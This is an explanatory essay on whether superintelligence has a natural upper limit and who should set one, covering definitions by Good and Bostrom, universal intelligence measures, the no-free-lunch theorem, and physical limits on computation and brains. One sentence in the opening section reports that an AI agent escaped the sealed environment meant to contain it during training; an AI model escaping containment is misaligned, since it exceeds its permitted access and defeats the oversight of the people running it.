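# Whether superintelligence has a natural limit, and who should set one

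## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1960s about whether machines could reach this level. If they can, do logic, physics or the unpredictability of the world limit how intelligent a machine can become? And if that limit is too high to protect anyone, who should decide how capable AI may become?

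By late 2026 the companies building the most capable AI were publicly asking who should set a limit on superintelligence. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They left it to society to decide how far it should exceed human intelligence, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say what the first limit should be. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had similarly written that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

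Nobody has shown whether AI capability would stop increasing by itself, or where. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go," and added that we were about to find out. By December 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) described the mathematical world as in disarray over the proof. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, were writing software, and one had escaped the sealed environment meant to contain it during training.

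### Superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known definition, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good did not try to follow the sequence to its end. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and Good asked in the abstract, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

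The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later writers use. For Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a superintelligence is an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and the fields that count include wisdom and social skill as well as creative work in science. It could run on one computer, on a network of them or on cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. (In 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a far looser use of the word.)

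The definition excludes narrow systems and groups of people. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rules out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good at only one narrow thing and not vastly better than the best humans even at that. By the same reasoning, proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to qualify a system, however hard the problem. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they do not qualify because they are not single intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. Bostrom's example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

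In *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes three ways an intellect can be better than ours.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation (a program that reproduces the workings of a brain) running on fast hardware. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times biological speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day if it ran at a million times.

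A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller intellects whose combined performance is far better than anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population of seven billion. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. It is less clear what they would achieve. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, one reader objected that the world may now have a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One participant conceded that no readily available evidence could show which explanation was right. Under either one, 700,000 geniuses would produce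 much less than 700,000 times the work of one.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom illustrates this with the gap between people and chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than we do, and intensive training by humans does not bring a chimpanzee close to human abilities, so much of our advantage must come from how the human brain is built. A quality superintelligence would exceed our intelligence by at least as much as we exceed that of those animals. It might solve problems whose parts are too interdependent to be split up and checked separately, which large teams of ordinary minds handle badly.

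The 1998 and 2014 definitions are somewhat in tension. MegaEarth is a loosely organised society, so it would not count as an intellect under the earlier definition. This matters to anyone who wants to limit superintelligence, because a million copies of a human-level system might count as one under the 2014 definition but not the 1998 one. Bostrom also became more careful about wisdom. In 1998 he included it among the fields in which a superintelligence had to excel. By 2014 he allowed that a collective superintelligence could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet still get a few of the most important things wrong, to the point of destroying itself.

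All of these definitions set a minimum level of capability for superintelligence, but don't specify how far past it a system could go. A machine slightly above the minimum and one a billion times more capable both qualify. *Superintelligence 5* states that we do not know how smart a biological or synthetic intelligence can be, but that we can be confident synthetic ones can be much more intelligent than biological ones.

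The floor for superintelligence also changes, because it is relative to people. Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the early twenty-first century. He remarks that by Pleistocene standards, present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence, since there are at least a thousand times more people now. OpenAI's proposed limit is also relative to people, so it could rise as human abilities grow, whereas a natural limit would not.

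Headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance, connects the floor to any such ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because an attentive adult already plays perfectly. If most tasks were like that, superintelligence as Bostrom defines it could not exist.

### Natural, practical and set limits

Physics, cost and law each limit a car's speed. Physics forbids any car to reach the speed of light, about 1.08 billion kilometres an hour, and neither money nor legislation can change that. Cost limits an ordinary family car to perhaps 200 kilometres an hour. The power a car needs to push through the air grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so going twice as fast takes about eight times the power, and few buyers would pay for it. Someone with enough money can go faster, and in 1997 a British team drove a jet-powered car past the speed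 of sound. Drivers can ignore the legal limit, which is usually 130 kilometres an hour on a French motorway, and the government can change it.

The same three kinds of limit could apply to AI. A natural limit is a bound on intelligence that logic, physics or the structure of the world imposes, whatever anyone decides. A practical limit is a point below that where progress slows or stops for lack of money, energy, data, time or ideas. A set limit is a bound that people choose and try to enforce. As with the car, the three can be very far apart, and someone who finds one still knows little about the others.

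Practical limits are easily mistaken for natural ones. Bostrom distinguished them in 1998 when asking how long computers could keep getting faster at the exponential rate known as Moore's law. A natural limit certainly exists, because the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could add volume only as the cube of time, which an exponential eventually overtakes. But Bostrom expected the trend to become unreliable long before that. A modern chip factory already cost over $2 billion, and funding would have to level off eventually. Bostrom also expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its own physical limit in about 2007, but did not expect progress to end there, since computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.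 So a slowdown in AI would not by itself show that anyone had found a natural limit, since it might last only until somebody found more money or a better method.

A limit that people set can cap how capable AI becomes, as Altman and Brockman proposed in 2026, or how fast it improves, which was one of the options in OpenAI's 2023 essay. Slowing the growth of capability so that safeguards can keep up is now called pacing, and it doesn't fix how capable AI eventually becomes.

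In 2017 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, drew up 23 principles for AI. One of them, "Capability Caution", holds that since there is no consensus we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Taken literally, this rules out being sure either that AI will stall near the human level or that it can improve forever.

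People mostly took the principle as a warning against complacency. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) took it to mean that until there is concrete evidence, it is safer to assume AI has no upper limit, which is a stronger claim than the principle itself. Conn also asked five researchers for their views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared the principle to cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case by default. Yampolskiy said we should assume that AI will become maximally capable, and that if this turns out to be wrong, we will still be in great shape. Stefano Ermon of Stanford also preferred to play safe, because people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present.

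Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording and disliked what it seemed to imply. Weld thought that talk of imminent superhuman AI drew attention from nearer dangers, such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. This is a fair objection to Yampolskiy's argument in particular, because preparing for the worst case is only harmless if the preparation costs nothing. (Nine years later, with AI proving famous conjectures, the "very soon" that bothered Weld looks a good deal less far-fetched.)

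The two IBM researchers whom Conn interviewed raised other issues. Guruduth Banavar wanted to avoid assuming upper limits so as not to place "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is a worry about limits that people set. Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI systems could do together. One can accept the principle as a statement of ignorance about AI's natural limit and still want people to impose a lower one. That ignorance is a reason to consider doing so, since nobody can count on a natural limit to stop AI at a safe level.

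### How current AI systems work

Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". The systems behind the present debate do use large neural networks, and most are large language models or build on one. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Repeating this step produces an essay, a proof or a piece of software. An agent is the same kind of model connected to tools, so that a computer executes some of the text it produces as commands.

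Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over trillions of tokens of existing text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. The pretraining loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours for its limits, expresses the same thing on another scale. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a human or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. So pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, while reinforcement learning can teach it any method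 that scores well, including methods that no person ever wrote down. Neither stage has the human level built in as a maximum. Even in pretraining, the next number in a printed table of measurements came from nature, and predicting it well may take more knowledge than the person who typed it had. Reinforcement learning does need a reliable score, which is much easier to get for a computer program than for a political strategy.

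Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers care about this number because pretraining loss has tended to fall fairly regularly as compute grows, and because chips and electricity are expensive. This is why many arguments about practical limits are arguments about compute. Compute alone is an incomplete measure of progress, because algorithms also improve. If a better algorithm reaches the same loss with half the operations, researchers count this as a doubling of effective compute. Effective compute can therefore keep growing for a while without new data centres.

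## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can have a maximum

To say whether intelligence has a maximum, we need a way to tell which of two agents is more intelligent. This is easy in noughts and crosses, since nobody can improve on a player who never makes a mistake. For intelligence in general, someone has to decide which tasks count and how much each counts. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about an upper bound on intelligence. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was a bit like asking for "an upper bound on strength". Strength takes many forms, and the answer depends on which one you mean.

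### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious general scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats indefinitely. The agent's score is

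Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons, and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. These environments can involve chance, so long as a program can calculate the probabilities. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ over its whole life. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some fixed computer, the reference machine. Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

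Capping the total reward avoids having to choose how much less later rewards should count than earlier ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step from the start, while another earns 0.2 per step during 80 steps of exploring and 1.0 per step after that. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. A fixed discount on later rewards would favour one of them in advance. With a capped total, the rewards in each environment reflect how much early success is worth there.

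The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

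Deep Blue does badly on this scale. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in the others. It scores lower than a crude learner that records which actions have earned a reward after which observations, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a learner can use. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

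The score is defined so that no agent can get more than 1. No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights add up to at most 1 because no program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. (For example, the programs 0, 10 and 110 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 add up to 7/8.) Like the top mark of 100 in an exam, this limit comes from the marking scale and is little guide to how hard the test is.

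The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicted those events. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and even if K were known, the calculation would be too long to carry out.

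*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, the maximum on this scale. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in a long table, although nobody has a general method for working out the entries. Since no computable agent reaches the maximum, there is always another that scores higher, so the scale has a maximum but no most intelligent computable agent.

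### Choosing the reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, so the ranking of agents can depend on it too. In a toy example, a general learner and a chess program face three environments. The first rewards pressing the same button every time, the second rewards alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. On machine A, the shortest programs describing these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, respectively. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes 1 bit and the button games take 2 and 3.

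| Environment | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating buttons | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.0125, or about 0.66, and the chess program scores 0.25. On machine B, the same learner drops to about 0.38 and the same chess program rises to about 0.56.

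An agent that earned the full reward in all three environments would come first on both machines, but no agent can earn the full reward in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note for the first twelve rounds, so any sensible player says "Yes" in the thirteenth, and the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. In another environment, the thirteenth "Yes" wins another $10. The first twelve rounds are identical in both, so no agent can get the best possible result in each. Whether "Yes" is the intelligent answer depends on how much weight each environment has.

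Leike and Hutter used this to give AIXI a very low score. They defined an environment where the first action AIXI chooses under one reference machine leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then switched to a second machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9% of the weight, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

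This is consistent with the well-known theorem that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant. Adding a constant number of bits to K divides a weight by a constant factor, and that factor can be large. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. For a program that only predicts a sequence, a bad choice of machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent that acts may never recover from its first mistake.

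Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The 2015 result doesn't refute that expectation, because it relies on machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor itself as a basis for the weights. So mathematics gives a maximum for each choice of weights, but people have to choose the weights. Practical tests require further judgement because they have to approximate the measure, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence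 Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) sets out to do.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible under any sensible weighting of problems. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if the problems are weighted equally.

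Suppose a predictor sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. If all eight three-digit strings are equally likely, the third digit is 0 half the time whatever came before, so every method of guessing is right 50% of the time. If instead 000 and 111 each occur 40% of the time and the other six strings share the remaining 20% equally, a predictor that always repeats the second digit is right about 87% of the time, while one that always guesses the opposite is right about 13% of the time.

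The theorem therefore assumes that the world has no more structure than a random string. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. They said a more general theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, but they knew of none. Our universe is very unusual among the environments the theorem covers, since the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere in it. An agent suited to this universe would do badly in most of the universes one could define, but that wouldn't make it do any worse in this one.

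The theorem does establish that a learner has to start with assumptions about what it is learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet further concluded that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and to some extent in three, but they're effectively helpless in four. For Chollet, intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and the range that people can study is the one relevant to humans. He directly disagreed with Legg and Hutter, who wanted a single scale for everything. He still saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and thought that machines might exceed it or cover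 a wider range of tasks.

### Skill gained per unit of experience

Chollet also objected to measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can improve performance by adding training data. In the late 2010s, OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. A program could master any video game by just looking up the most similar situation in a big enough table, and few people would call it intelligent.

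*On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from the old ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. If two systems have the same prior knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

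This measure has an information-theoretic maximum if the range of tasks and the learner's prior knowledge are fixed. Suppose a learner knows that a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and each example gives it one yes-or-no answer. An answer can rule out at most half the candidates on average, so the learner needs at least ten examples to be sure of the rule. If a person needs thirty, no machine could be more than three times as efficient. For real tasks like learning a language or a trade, nobody knows how many candidates there are or what a person already knows at birth, so nobody can say how close people come to the maximum.

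Even if people were close to the maximum, this would not put a low limit on what AI can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's approach compares how efficiently systems use data, not how well they end up performing. A system could need a thousand times as much practice as a person and still end up better than every person at every task, if someone could supply the practice. It would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but would score low on Chollet's measure. Chollet's definition also doesn't count computing time, so a system could learn with perfect efficiency and still take a century to answer a question.

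### Many dimensions and no ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence does not form a scale with animals below us and future machines above us. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. On this view, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and the machines we build will be different from us but not above us.

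*Princeton CITP's Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparison is still meaningful. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blog's author at all of them, so it is easy to say who is the better player. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better on every dimension.

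One reader responded that we know which skills make up centre fielding, but don't have nearly as good a list for intelligence. This is a fair point, and a theorem supports it. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, one can define an environment that rewards the particular habits of the weaker one. So Kelly is right if the list of dimensions has no end. But people who worry about superintelligence have a much shorter list in mind, which includes skills like science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in practically every field, so a system could meet it even if squirrels were still better at remembering where they buried their acorns.

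Kelly also argued that engineering always involves tradeoffs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. This is plausible for a brain that has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, but much weaker for software, because a data centre can store a thousand specialised programs and another program that chooses between them. Kelly pointed out that even after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a computer can switch between programs in a fraction of a second, whereas a crane can't become a sewing machine.

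Finally, Kelly argued that no physical quantity is infinite, so each dimension of intelligence must be finite too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite maximum could still be far above the human level. The speed of light is finite, and it is about 30 million times a sprinter's speed. Kelly also gave examples that count against humans being at the maximum, including calculators that are better than us at arithmetic and search engines that hold every word of billions of web pages.

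### Bounded scores and bounded computing

Five years after the paper with Legg, Hutter accepted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the universal measure has an upper bound, and that at face value this would rule out an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise far beyond the human level. There clearly couldn't be one in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy. Chess has one too, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer we could build can carry it out, so players can keep improving without ever reaching the maximum.

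Hutter then showed that a change of scale can make the bound disappear. If I is a chess program's score between 0 and 1, one can report 1/(1 − I) instead. This ranks all programs in the same order, but 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, with no upper limit. Hutter found the original scale more natural and doubted that the new one described a real explosion. Which scale is more natural seems to depend on what the score is for. If I is the share of games a program doesn't lose, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games it plays per loss. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes almost no difference to someone watching a single game, but someone who loses everything at the program's first defeat can expect to last ten times as long.

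So whether the scores have an upper bound matters less than how much an agent gains in the world by moving closer to the top. Hutter suggested that among very advanced agents, a tiny difference in score might decide which survives or holds power. He compared this to a race decided by a split second, which he called "an admittedly weak analogy".

Where people stand on the scale is just as uncertain. Hutter considered whether we are already close to the top, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Some behaviour that once looked irrational makes sense given the person's actual goals, so perhaps people are nearly optimal at achieving what they want. Hutter doubted this but could not rule it out, and found no good argument that humans should be near the top even of what biology allows. The doubt seems right, since even people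 who want above all to win at chess lose to a cheap computer.

Christiano told Patel that there must be a best way to use a fixed amount of computing. There are only finitely many ways to arrange, say, 10⁴⁰ operations, so at least one of them is best, whatever "best" means. Without a limit on computing or program length, he thought there was probably no upper bound on intelligence. There is still an ideal way to behave for a particular goal, but working it out would probably involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, which is far too slow for any physical machine.

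One can picture this as a curve showing the best achievable performance for each amount of computing. The curve never falls, because a system with more computing than it needs can leave the excess unused. For noughts and crosses it flattens almost immediately, but for chess it flattens only with far more computing than any existing computer has. Nobody knows its shape for running a company or doing physics. Real systems lie below the curve, and it is hard to tell how far. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs 1,000 bits long, so knowing that one of them is the best helps very little in finding it.

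## What physics allows a thinking machine

The best performance a machine can reach depends on how much computing it can do, which physics limits through energy, size and heat. These limits hold whatever the machine is made of, so they apply to brains too.

### Energy, speed and memory

Erasing information always produces heat. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up the same whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

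E = kT ln 2 for each bit erased.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at this minimum would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. The minimum falls with temperature. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) puts it about a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, though a computer may need a lot of cooling to stay that cold.

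Landauer's bound only applies to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores the original. The operation AND does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which in principle need not give off any heat. In practice it would still have to correct errors, which erases information because it turns several wrong states into the same right one.

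Energy also limits a computer's speed. Each step of a computation has to take the computer into a state that is clearly distinguishable from the last one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this can happen at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10³³ steps a second. Dividing the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total number of steps a second unchanged.

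The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and E includes the energy of the mass itself. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, this comes to about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. Bostrom used the bound in 1998 to argue that exponential growth in computing must end, but it is too loose to be of practical use in designing a computer. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses it to make the qualitative point that no physical system can hold infinite information.

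### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied these bounds to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimated the computer's memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below the Bekenstein bound, by calculating how many states a litre of radiation with that energy could have.

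Nobody could build the ultimate laptop. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy stays in the mass of the particles, where it does no computing. The ultimate laptop would have to convert all of its mass into energy, which would turn its memory into a plasma at about a billion degrees. Lloyd compared this to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if something could contain the plasma, Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat if it made more than one error in ten billion operations. Clearing the errors at that rate would still require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the entire output of the sun, to pass through an object the size of a milk carton.

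Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would do 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Much faster switching would take more energy than the chemical bonds could withstand. The machine would also have to be almost perfectly reversible, because if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

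### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ more than a millionfold, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, got a few trillion operations a second when they counted only the information in the electrical pulses that neurons send. Counting each time a neuron or synapse (a junction between neurons) fires gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. They prefer to count every molecule that carries a signal across a synapse. They multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10 firings a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules per synapse, and got 10¹⁹ operations a second.

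The more important question for AI is how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, on numbers stored to a limited precision. Modelling neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce the brain's abilities seemed to take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates scaled up from programs that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, since it is unclear how well those parts represent the rest of the brain.

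Carlsmith also used Landauer's bound to estimate a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. If each FLOP's worth of work in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. Carlsmith didn't consider this kind of argument conclusive, but thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the ceiling. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

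Even 10²¹ is 19 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. We can therefore be confident that physics allows far more computing than a brain does, even if we are very unsure how much a brain does.

It is less clear whether brains are still more energy-efficient than chips. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimated that AI hardware achieves about 10¹² FLOP per joule in real use, and the brain the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵. *More than MACs* (2025) put the brain at only 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips it surveyed fell below this range, but some that use low-precision numbers reached its lower end. The two estimates for the brain don't overlap, so I wouldn't put much weight on any claim about exactly how far ahead the brain is.

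### What holds brains back

Neurons send signals by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. As Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains, heat alone can shake a channel open, so a neuron needs many channels to tell a real signal from noise. Thinner axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, have room for fewer channels. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would be more reliable, but opening them would take more energy, and the brain already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest while making up 2% of its weight.

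Larger brains also need longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. Wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that brains face a hard limit and thought diminishing returns more likely.

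Machines avoid most of these limits. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains, and it doesn't have to fit in a skull. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times faster than the 100 metres a second of a fast axon. Very small transistors become unreliable because a single stray atom can change how they behave. But engineers can switch to a new material or start a design from scratch, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and that identical copies can pool what they learn.

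Machines could think much faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one neural pulse took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster. This estimate assumes that someone has the right software, and it leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, which nobody knows how to count.

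### Size and unity

A very large mind must either think slowly as a whole or split into parts, because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a planet-sized computer could take only about 25 steps a second if all its parts had to stay synchronized. A synchronized computer that took one step every nanosecond could be no more than centimetres across.

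A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind could therefore extend about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it below human speed. If the same mind ran a million times faster, as in one of Bostrom's examples of speed superintelligence, it would have to fit within 30 metres.

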